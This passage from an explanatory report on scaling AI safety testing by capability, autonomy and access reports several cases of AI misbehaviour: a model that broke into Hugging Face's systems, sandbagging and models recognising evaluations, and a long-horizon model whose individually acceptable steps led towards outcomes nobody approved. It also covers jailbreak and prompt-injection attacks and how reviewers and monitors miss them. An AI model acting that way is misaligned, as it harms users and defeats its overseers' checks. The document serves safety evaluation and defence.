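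Since then, two techniques have weakened the link between training compute and capability. The first is reasoning at run time, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Using more compute at that stage often improves the answers, but it doesn't count as training compute. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and gave this as a reason why evaluations needed to keep up with more frequent releases.

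The same model can therefore have one training-compute figure and several levels of ability, depending on how much reasoning time the user allows. OpenAI accounts for this by evaluating models at their highest-capability settings, using the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. A deployer who tests a product on a quick setting and later switches to a slower one should test again, even though the training compute hasn't changed.

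The second technique is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with the Chinese developer DeepSeek's large reasoning model. One small model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that almost certainly took far more compute to train, solved 9.3%. A regulator could add the larger model's training compute to the small one's, but would then have to trace the source of the training data, which is much harder than counting chips.

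OpenAI instead looks at the parent model. If it has already judged that the parent falls below its thresholds, a distilled copy normally needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a large gain in ability.

Reasoning and distillation both make models more capable than their training compute suggests. A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which models must be examined, since examining a harmless one takes only modest effort. But falling below the threshold is a poor reason to leave a model unexamined.

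### Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of its rules for catastrophic risks, shows how a developer can turn these measures into a testing schedule. Anthropic first asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model did better on automated tests in risky subjects by an amount equal to at least a fourfold increase in Effective Compute.
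- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out capability had accumulated.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order an assessment. Otherwise no further testing was necessary.

The name Effective Compute is slightly misleading, because the trigger measured capability and expressed it in units of compute. A fourfold increase means that the new model performs as well as the old one would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the compute. Doubling the compute and using training methods that are twice as efficient would together have about the same effect. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good way to measure improvements made after the main training.

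A comprehensive assessment required Anthropic to map the likely routes to catastrophe, test whether the model had the skills needed to follow them, try to draw out those skills as a realistic attacker would, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next assessment. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might jailbreak or steal it. Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month.

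This work evaluated the models' capabilities. Adversarial testing of the safeguards came later, and only for some models. One threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well short of this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply stronger safeguards. It then had to attack those safeguards and show that people with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently.

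The policy set no number of hours for these attacks and no pass mark. Anthropic explained that a sensible pass mark depends on how well it monitors the model and how fast it can respond to a jailbreak, which fits the model of expected harm above. The fourfold trigger determined only when Anthropic measured capability, and the result determined only whether it had to attack the safeguards.

An earlier version of the policy required assessments every three months. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A weak test is worse than a late one because it can make a dangerous model look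 harmless and let the developer skip further testing.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise from the new policy, reasoning that the overall danger depends on what other developers do.

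It dropped the fourfold trigger too. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. It must publish a separate analysis in two cases:

- It releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
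- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

"Significantly more capable" has no numerical definition, so outsiders can't tell when Anthropic has reached it. They couldn't check Effective Compute either, because Anthropic calculated it from its own tests and called the method an open research question. They can check the time-based part of the rule, which is still in place.

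The new policy no longer has a trigger that automatically comes sooner when progress speeds up. To illustrate how it measures progress, Anthropic supposes that computing and efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold gain in effective scale. At that pace, a fourfold gain takes about 7.6 months, so the old six-month limit would usually have come first. If the pace doubled, to 81-fold in a year, a fourfold gain would take 3.8 months and the capability trigger would have come first.

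Anthropic also has a way to describe the amount of adversarial testing without counting hours. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounties combined. The company compared an automated system with bounties that attacked its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. This is a better standard than a number of GPU-hours because it is based on what attackers find. However, it compares Anthropic's system only with people who took part in a bounty. A hostile government might do better than both the system and the participants, and Anthropic gives that as a reason to keep improving.

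These triggers govern testing and publication, and Anthropic can still stop for other reasons. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which the company's chief executive announced the pause, also proposed laws that would require risk assessment, testing and audits.

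### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without a person |
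| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems alone, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

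OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

Testing increases in steps as models become more capable. Every model covered by OpenAI's framework goes through automated evaluations, and a score above a preset level suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can then ask for a "deep dive", which might include attacks by human experts or experiments in a biology laboratory. Above the High threshold, OpenAI may also have outsiders attack the safeguards. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards it has already tested, so a later product built on the same model should need much less of this testing than the first, provided its safeguards and conditions of use are the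 same.

OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in practice with GPT-6 Astra. The company explained that it had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High because Sol could find flaws and parts of attacks but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by itself. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then scaled up tests of its safeguards and security, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, paused internal work that didn't meet the new standards, and arranged tests by government agencies and safety organisations.

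OpenAI took these steps before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's older policy likewise treated a model that might have crossed a threshold as having crossed it. This is the safer way to use an uncertain measurement, because testers can easily underestimate a model.

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In practice, the company mostly slowed development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI paused partly because another of its models had, in a separate incident, broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned training run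 for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and continued smaller work under stricter controls in the meantime.

OpenAI also set the amount of monitoring by capability. For models at least as capable as Sol, it required its new monitors on all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. For Astra, it required them whenever the model used tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Monitoring requires this extra computing for as long as the models run, and the amount grows with use, whereas a deployer can finish a round of adversarial testing.

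OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that answers to that test might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new one from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on the new test, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

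OpenAI says the higher rating led to more adversarial testing, but readers can't confirm this from its published GPU-hours, which aren't comparable between the two models.

The framework is due for replacement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges safeguards by stage: research, internal use and public release. This makes sense because the dangers that summer appeared before release.

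Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI handles outside its own framework.

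### Capability and the size of the harm

People may want to test more capable models more heavily because they think capability makes failures more harmful, changes how often they happen, or makes testing harder. The evidence is strongest for the first claim.

A jailbreak can't give an attacker abilities that the model lacks. Somebody who gets past the safeguards of a weak model and asks for a new way into a well-protected browser will probably get code that doesn't work. The same jailbreak on Astra could produce a working attack. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic measure capability with the safeguards removed, and attack the safeguards only if the results are worrying. This order saves money because experts don't spend months looking for jailbreaks that would yield nothing dangerous.

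Using these thresholds saves money only on testing for catastrophic risks. A weak model can still encourage self-harm or approve a false refund. Deployment B, the refund agent, runs a small model that would cross none of the thresholds, yet in the earlier example it loses thousands of dollars a year to attackers. A stronger model would have the same $50 limit on each payment.

Capability also doesn't distinguish between deployments that share a model. A, the homework chatbot, and C, the hospital server agent, use the same model, so C's owner needs other variables to see why C deserves more testing. The owner can usually look up the model's capability rating before testing starts, though, because OpenAI publishes it for major releases.

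Capability matters most for deployment D, the group of research agents. It runs the laboratory's strongest model, which has no public system card yet. A rule that applied only after release would miss the period when the laboratory knows least about the model. The 30-day rule in Anthropic's current policy covers some such models, but a model can still work for up to a month after the company's finding before the analysis is published.

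### Capability and the chance of failure

In theory, greater capability could raise or lower the chance of failure. Suppose an attacker encodes a harmful request. A weak model may not be able to decode it, so the attack fails. A stronger model can decode it and might comply, while an even stronger one might recognise the trick.

The largest direct test found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents across 44 realistic scenarios. They tried to make the agents break their deployers' rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. Of 1.8 million attacks, more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30.

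The researchers then turned the best attacks into a benchmark and tested 19 models on it. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attack attempts. An agent's resistance to attack had only a limited correlation with the model's size, its capability or the compute it used at run time.

The two sets of numbers are consistent. If each attempt had an independent one in 30 chance of success, a hundred attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time. A deployer who made only ten attempts against each rule would see no successes in 71% of cases and might conclude that the agent was safe.

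This result is good evidence against assuming that a more capable model will be more secure, but weaker evidence that capability has no effect. All the models were fairly advanced, so the range of capability was narrow. If nearly every agent fails within 100 attempts, the test also can't distinguish well between them. Developers put different amounts of work into security too, which could hide an effect of capability in either direction.

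In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) used language models in place of human attackers and tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models from different families and of different sizes. More capable models were better attackers. Attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker, and the capability gap between them predicted the success rate against a given target. Attackers that scored well on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, an academic test, did better, which suggests that skill at persuasion matters.

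The capability gap between attacker and target mattered a lot in one study, while the target's capability mattered little in the other, probably because the attackers were different. The competition drew many inventive people who could learn from each failure. If they were well ahead of every target, differences between the targets would hardly show. The automated attackers ranged from much weaker than their targets to much stronger, so the same differences were easier to see.

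The gap makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. In the skilled campaign described earlier, a failed attack cut the odds that a system was unsafe by a factor of nine. Suppose the same attackers face a much more capable model and now break only 30% of unsafe systems instead of 90%, and 3% of acceptable ones instead of 10%. A failed attack then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.97, a cut of only 28%. It would take seven independent failed campaigns to provide as much evidence as one did before. The harm rate has fallen, but partly because the testers can no longer keep up, so the drop overstates any improvement in safety.

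The gap can also close after release, because attackers get access to better models while the deployed one stays the same. A deployment that was safe in January might be easy to break by December. The owner should repeat the attacks when much stronger attacking models become available, even if the deployment hasn't changed. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to review approved safeguards at least once a year, which is infrequent given how fast models improve.

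In a newer comparison, Astra is far more capable than Sol at cyberattacks, but it refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also tested what the models did after an automatic reviewer rejected one of their actions, and Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

OpenAI credits new training methods for much of this, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability. The jailbreak figures may also overstate Astra's resistance. If some of the test attacks came from campaigns against earlier models, they were designed for models like Sol rather than Astra. The comparison does show that a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to break, and that a developer can make a model more dangerous and harder to misuse at the same time.

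Together, these results give no fixed adjustment for capability that a deployer could use in a formula for the chance of failure. The deployer has to measure that chance on the model itself, using attackers strong enough to find its weaknesses.

### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI watches for sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than in real use, for instance by hiding an ability. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to use a method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

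If an unsafe model recognises a share *a* of the tests and never misbehaves in those, its harm rate under test falls from *p* to *p* × (1 − *a*), so testers need 1/(1 − *a*) times as many clean trials. Showing a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 then takes 60,000 clean trials instead of 30,000 if the model recognises half the tests, and 300,000 if it recognises 90%, while no number is enough if it recognises them all.

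Testers don't know a, so they can't work out how many extra trials to run. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as limitations that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often, and may be better at acting covertly, than the company believes. These warnings are a reason to take the problem seriously, but they don't measure how recognition grows with capability or show how much extra testing is needed.

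Firmer evidence shows that it is harder to rule out that a more capable model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that such judgements were becoming harder to make with confidence and more subjective than it would like. It decided to write sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI faced a simpler form of this difficulty when Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench. The test could not measure how much further Astra's ability went, so OpenAI had to pay for new tests and for experts.

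A capable model may therefore need a larger testing budget even if it fails no more often than a weak one. The extra money should go first to tests that the model can't easily distinguish from real work. OpenAI does this cheaply for chatbots by having a new model continue past ChatGPT conversations. C's owner could do something similar by copying a week of real server logs into an isolated system and planting a few hostile instructions among the ordinary errors.

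## Autonomy

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving its steps. The homework chatbot (A) and the hospital server agent (C) run the same model, but C works for hours without anyone checking its commands. People easily confuse autonomy with capability, because developers tend to trust stronger models with longer jobs, and with affordances, because agents that work alone often have powerful tools.

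### The same agent with and without approval

Suppose the hospital group installs C at two sites. At one, an engineer must approve every command before C runs it. At the other, C runs its commands immediately and an engineer reads the log the next morning. Both copies use the same model and have the same administrator rights, so their capability and affordances are identical. If C misreads an error message and tries to wipe the wrong disk, only the engineer at the first site has a chance to stop it.

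An agent can have a lot of autonomy and almost no power. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large numbers of sums with nobody watching. The paper contrasts it with an agent that has many tools but asks its user for feedback. The second agent has less autonomy but could do far more damage.

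Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a mediocre one work alone on simple tasks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly uses separate settings for which actions an agent may take part in and how independently it may carry them out. Other scales tie autonomy to capability. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one on which agents reach higher levels of autonomy as AI becomes more capable. Capability limits how much autonomy is sensible, but the owner still decides how much to grant.

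### A standard that grades control and severity together

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, already bases the amount of checking on both autonomy and severity. The usual method of rating a hazard by its severity and probability works poorly for software because past data can't show how likely a particular function is to fail. The standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control.

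Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, summarises the four severity categories. A catastrophic failure could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, while a negligible one costs less than $100,000 and causes no injury serious enough for a lost day of work. Critical and marginal failures lie in between, with a boundary at $1 million. Each combination of severity and control gets an index from 1, the strictest, to 5:

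| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anyone to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
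| 4. Influential | Gives an operator information for decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing relevant to safety and gives no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index fixes the minimum work, and the standard also states how to record the risk if a programme skips that work:

| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety tests | High |
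| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety tests | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety tests | Medium |
| 4 | None specified | Safety tests | Low |
| 5 | None | None | Not a safety matter |

Autonomy makes the most difference when the potential harm is severe. Autonomous software gets index 1 if it could cause a catastrophe but only 3 if the harm would be marginal. Influential software that could cause a catastrophe also gets 3. When the harm would be negligible, the first four control categories all get index 4, so Deployment B, the refund agent with a $50 limit, would get 4 whether or not somebody approved each refund.

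C could cause deaths, so it gets index 1 if it runs unattended. Adding a monitor that leaves time to intervene would move it to category 2, but its index would still be 1. To reach category 3 and index 2, C would need both a person to complete each command and independent safeguards against every known hazard, so an approval button would not be enough. Whitford's other guide, *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial* (2015), adds that the influential category covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible harm. On that reading, C would not qualify for index 3 even if it only recommended commands.

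Going from index 3 to index 1 adds analysis of the design and code, but the testing requirement stays "in-depth", with no number of tests specified. The tutorial describes adversarial testing, though not by that name. Testers should try to show that suspected causes of failure can occur and that the safeguards against them don't work, using methods such as overloading the system, deliberately injecting faults and sending commands out of order. For a language model, extra tests would have to replace much of the code analysis.

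The rule about skipped work is worth copying. If a programme doesn't finish the tasks for index 1, its manager must either pay for them or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. But Whitford complains that programmes often assign the index and then test only the requirements they have labelled as safety matters, which at best meets the standard for index 3. Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) allows changes to the recommended tasks only if both buyer and developer approve them. A company that builds and deploys its own agent is both buyer and developer, so it would lack that check.

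No later edition appears to have replaced the matrix. The department amended the standard in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended version as current. The changes DeLuca and Vega describe in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024) concern harm to civilians, not software. In a companion briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), the two officials reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that a successor, MIL-STD-882F, was only a possibility. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) still treated 882E as the edition to meet.

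### Five levels for AI agents

The military categories also measure more than autonomy. The calculator agent might belong in category 5 because it controls nothing dangerous, even though nobody supervises it. Feng and colleagues propose a scale for AI agents that depends only on the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How C would work at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans the work and asks C for help with particular commands |
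| 2 | Collaborator | The engineer and C share the work, and the engineer can take over C's part |
| 3 | Consultant | C plans and acts but asks for advice, and the engineer can request changes |
| 4 | Approver | C asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | C makes every decision, and the engineer can only read logs or switch it off |

They illustrate the scale with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and gets the same request for research on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the agent suggests searches while the user does the research, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report.

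*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses these levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues also suggest that testers examine long-term planning more closely at levels 4 and 5, and perhaps concentrate at levels 2 and 3 on how the agent decides when to consult its user. If C ran at level 4, its testers should also try to make it treat a consequential command as routine, because it would not ask for approval of a command it considered routine.

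Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding more and more user involvement until it succeeds often enough. This procedure partly measures capability, because an incompetent agent needs help however much freedom its designers meant to give it. It also doesn't measure how carefully a real user would provide that help. Feng and colleagues recognise this second problem in another context, where they note that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself carries similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one click of approval.

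### Errors that nobody catches

In the model of expected harm above, autonomy acts mainly through the chance that nobody stops a failure. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error on a fraction *e* of its steps, and a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of those errors. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one uncaught error in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the results are:

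| Errors caught by the reviewer | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 63% |
| Half | 0.5% | 39% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

An agent that looks reliable in a ten-step demonstration will probably make at least one harmful error in a thousand-step job. To make the long job as safe as the short one, a reviewer would have to catch 99% of the errors.

Autonomy is different from the number of steps. A thousand separate one-step tasks would produce one expected error, the same as a single thousand-step run, but that error would spoil only one task. In a single run, later steps build on earlier ones. If C identifies the wrong server at step 40 and nobody notices, it may spend the remaining 960 steps trying to repair a machine that was working.

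The formula can also overstate the risk of long runs, because an agent may notice a mistake and undo it. Feng and colleagues point out that a user who doesn't understand very complex work may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

Supervision could make a large difference for C. In the earlier example, its expected loss was $1 million a year after monitors had stopped half of the harmful commands. An engineer who caught 90% of the rest would cut the loss to $100,000. Removing that engineer would increase the loss tenfold and, under the assumptions of the refund example, would about triple the best number of testing hours.

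### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable result

A reviewer who judges one step at a time can miss a failure even if every judgement is reasonable. Suppose an AI agent asks to copy patient records to a test server to investigate a fault. Two hours later, it asks to give an outside contractor access to that server. Different engineers might sensibly approve the two requests, and the contractor would then have access to the patients' records.

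OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports this kind of failure in a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led towards an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so assuming a constant error rate per step may be too optimistic.

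OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the missed ones low in severity. These situations were few and already known, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

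Testers therefore need to run some tasks at full length. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one run in 1,000 ends in harm takes about 3,000 runs without harm, or 3 million steps if each run has 1,000 steps. Testing 3 million disconnected steps would cost about as much but could not reveal the leak of patient records.

### How much autonomy users give

The best public figures on autonomy in real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with its models. Much of it concerns Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

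Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that greater capability wasn't the only cause.

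Anthropic also used its model Claude to classify 998,481 actions that agents took through its interface for outside developers. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. People were therefore least involved where mistakes were probably hardest to spot. Claude classified 0.8% of all the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These are rough estimates, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, and Anthropic couldn't see any checks that its customers made later.

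The study also shows why autonomy alone is a poor guide to testing. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A deployer who ranked them by autonomy would test the lower-risk system checks first.

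### Approval in name only

Critics can object that a person who approves every step may provide no real protection, so a rule that rewards approval would reward a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides strong evidence for this. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, although that figure alone proves little, since a careful reviewer would also approve most requests if nearly all were safe.

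Anthropic's experiment is more convincing. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results, and the testers were not protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than real users. Even so, the gap is very large. If C's engineers caught 13.6% of the harmful commands that got past its monitors, they would reduce its expected loss from $1 million to $864,000, while a checker that caught 89% would reduce it to $110,000. With the checker, C would be more autonomous by the definition used here, because no person would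 approve its steps, but it would also be much safer.

A deployer should therefore measure how many bad actions the reviewer catches, whether the reviewer is a person or a program. If the catch rate is near 90%, planting about 400 dangerous commands would measure it to within three percentage points. Testers should also attack the reviewer directly. Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, did this to auto mode's reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Such tests are especially important for an automated reviewer, because a command that gets past it once may do so every time.

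People may do better if they have fewer decisions to make. C runs a command every 18 seconds on average, so spending ten seconds on each would take an engineer more than 13 hours a day. If 0.8% of its commands were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an engineer would have about 38 of those to review a day, few enough to examine properly. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its individual requests, which is at least consistent with people thinking harder about larger decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, and much of C's work consists of such changes.

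### Settings that change after release

The other main objection is that a developer can't base testing on autonomy because users choose it later. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. The developer can change the setting too. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so many people's agents became more autonomous without a new model or new tools.

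Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has, and that tests before release can't fully predict it. It also advises governments not to require approval for every action. This advice suits Anthropic's commercial interests, but it also fits the evidence that people approve actions carelessly.

A developer can test the most autonomous setting its product allows instead of predicting what the average user will choose, because somebody will probably choose that setting. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, compared settings by attacking agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time when an automated reviewer checked the agent's actions. Full Access may also have given the agent wider permissions, so autonomy might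 not explain the whole difference. But a developer that tested only the reviewed setting would have seen less than a third of the failures found in Full Access mode.

If testing the most autonomous setting costs too much, the developer can remove that setting. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, with a new assessment whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. A change in the default setting should also lead to new tests, even if the existing certificate allows it. Limiting an agent to a lower level is useful only if that level involves real supervision. Otherwise a company could add an approval prompt that nobody reads, move its agent from level 5 to level 4, and cut the testing budget without preventing any errors.

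## Affordances: tools, permissions and access

The affordances of C, the hospital server agent, are everything through which it can affect the world, including its administrator rights, the logs it reads and its network connection. Once C runs a bad command, they determine how much damage it can do. Whether anyone can stop C before then depends on its autonomy. C's owner grants this access before testing starts, so it is one of the easier variables to know in advance.

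### From access to effects

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) makes the fullest argument for basing scrutiny on affordances. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, all at Apollo Research, start from the harm an AI system might do and trace it back through its causes. A system affects the world through its behaviour, which depends on its affordances, its capabilities and its propensities (what it tends to do among the things it can do). The earlier causes are its training, its security and its developer's decisions about how to release it. An auditor can examine each of these causes before any harm occurs.

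The framework separates three meanings of capability:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if it had any affordances you like.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present affordances to get more.

A model in cold storage can't hold a conversation, although it has the absolute capability to do so. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers but succeed if it has a browser and finds a calculator online, so the sum is within its reach. The homework chatbot (A) and C run the same model, so their absolute capabilities are probably similar, although different prompts can give one model different skills. C's contextual capabilities are much greater than A's.

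Sharkey and colleagues conclude that auditing should be proportional to a system's capabilities and its available affordances. They also want any proposed change in affordances to undergo an audit that includes a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations.

They don't say how to measure either quantity, so "proportional" can only mean that more of either calls for more auditing. Even that is too simple in extreme cases. Doubling the capability of a model in cold storage adds no immediate danger, which suggests that capability and affordances multiply each other's effects. The researchers do give two reasons to examine a very capable system with little access. Thieves are more likely to steal it, and it might persuade its testers to connect it to the internet.

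### How an attacker uses an agent's access

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains how ordinary kinds of access combine into a risk. Willison, a software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send information out.

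Language models can't reliably tell whose instructions they are reading. Suppose an attacker emails an AI assistant asking it to forward its owner's password-reset messages. The attack fails if the assistant can't read strangers' emails, can't see the inbox or can't send anything.

It is hard to stop an agent from sending data out, because even one that can only load an image from a web address can leak data by including it in the address. Some tools also provide all three kinds of access on their own. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that could read public comments, access private projects and publish changes.

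Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) credits Willison's idea and turns it into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do no more than two of these things in one session:

- process untrusted input;
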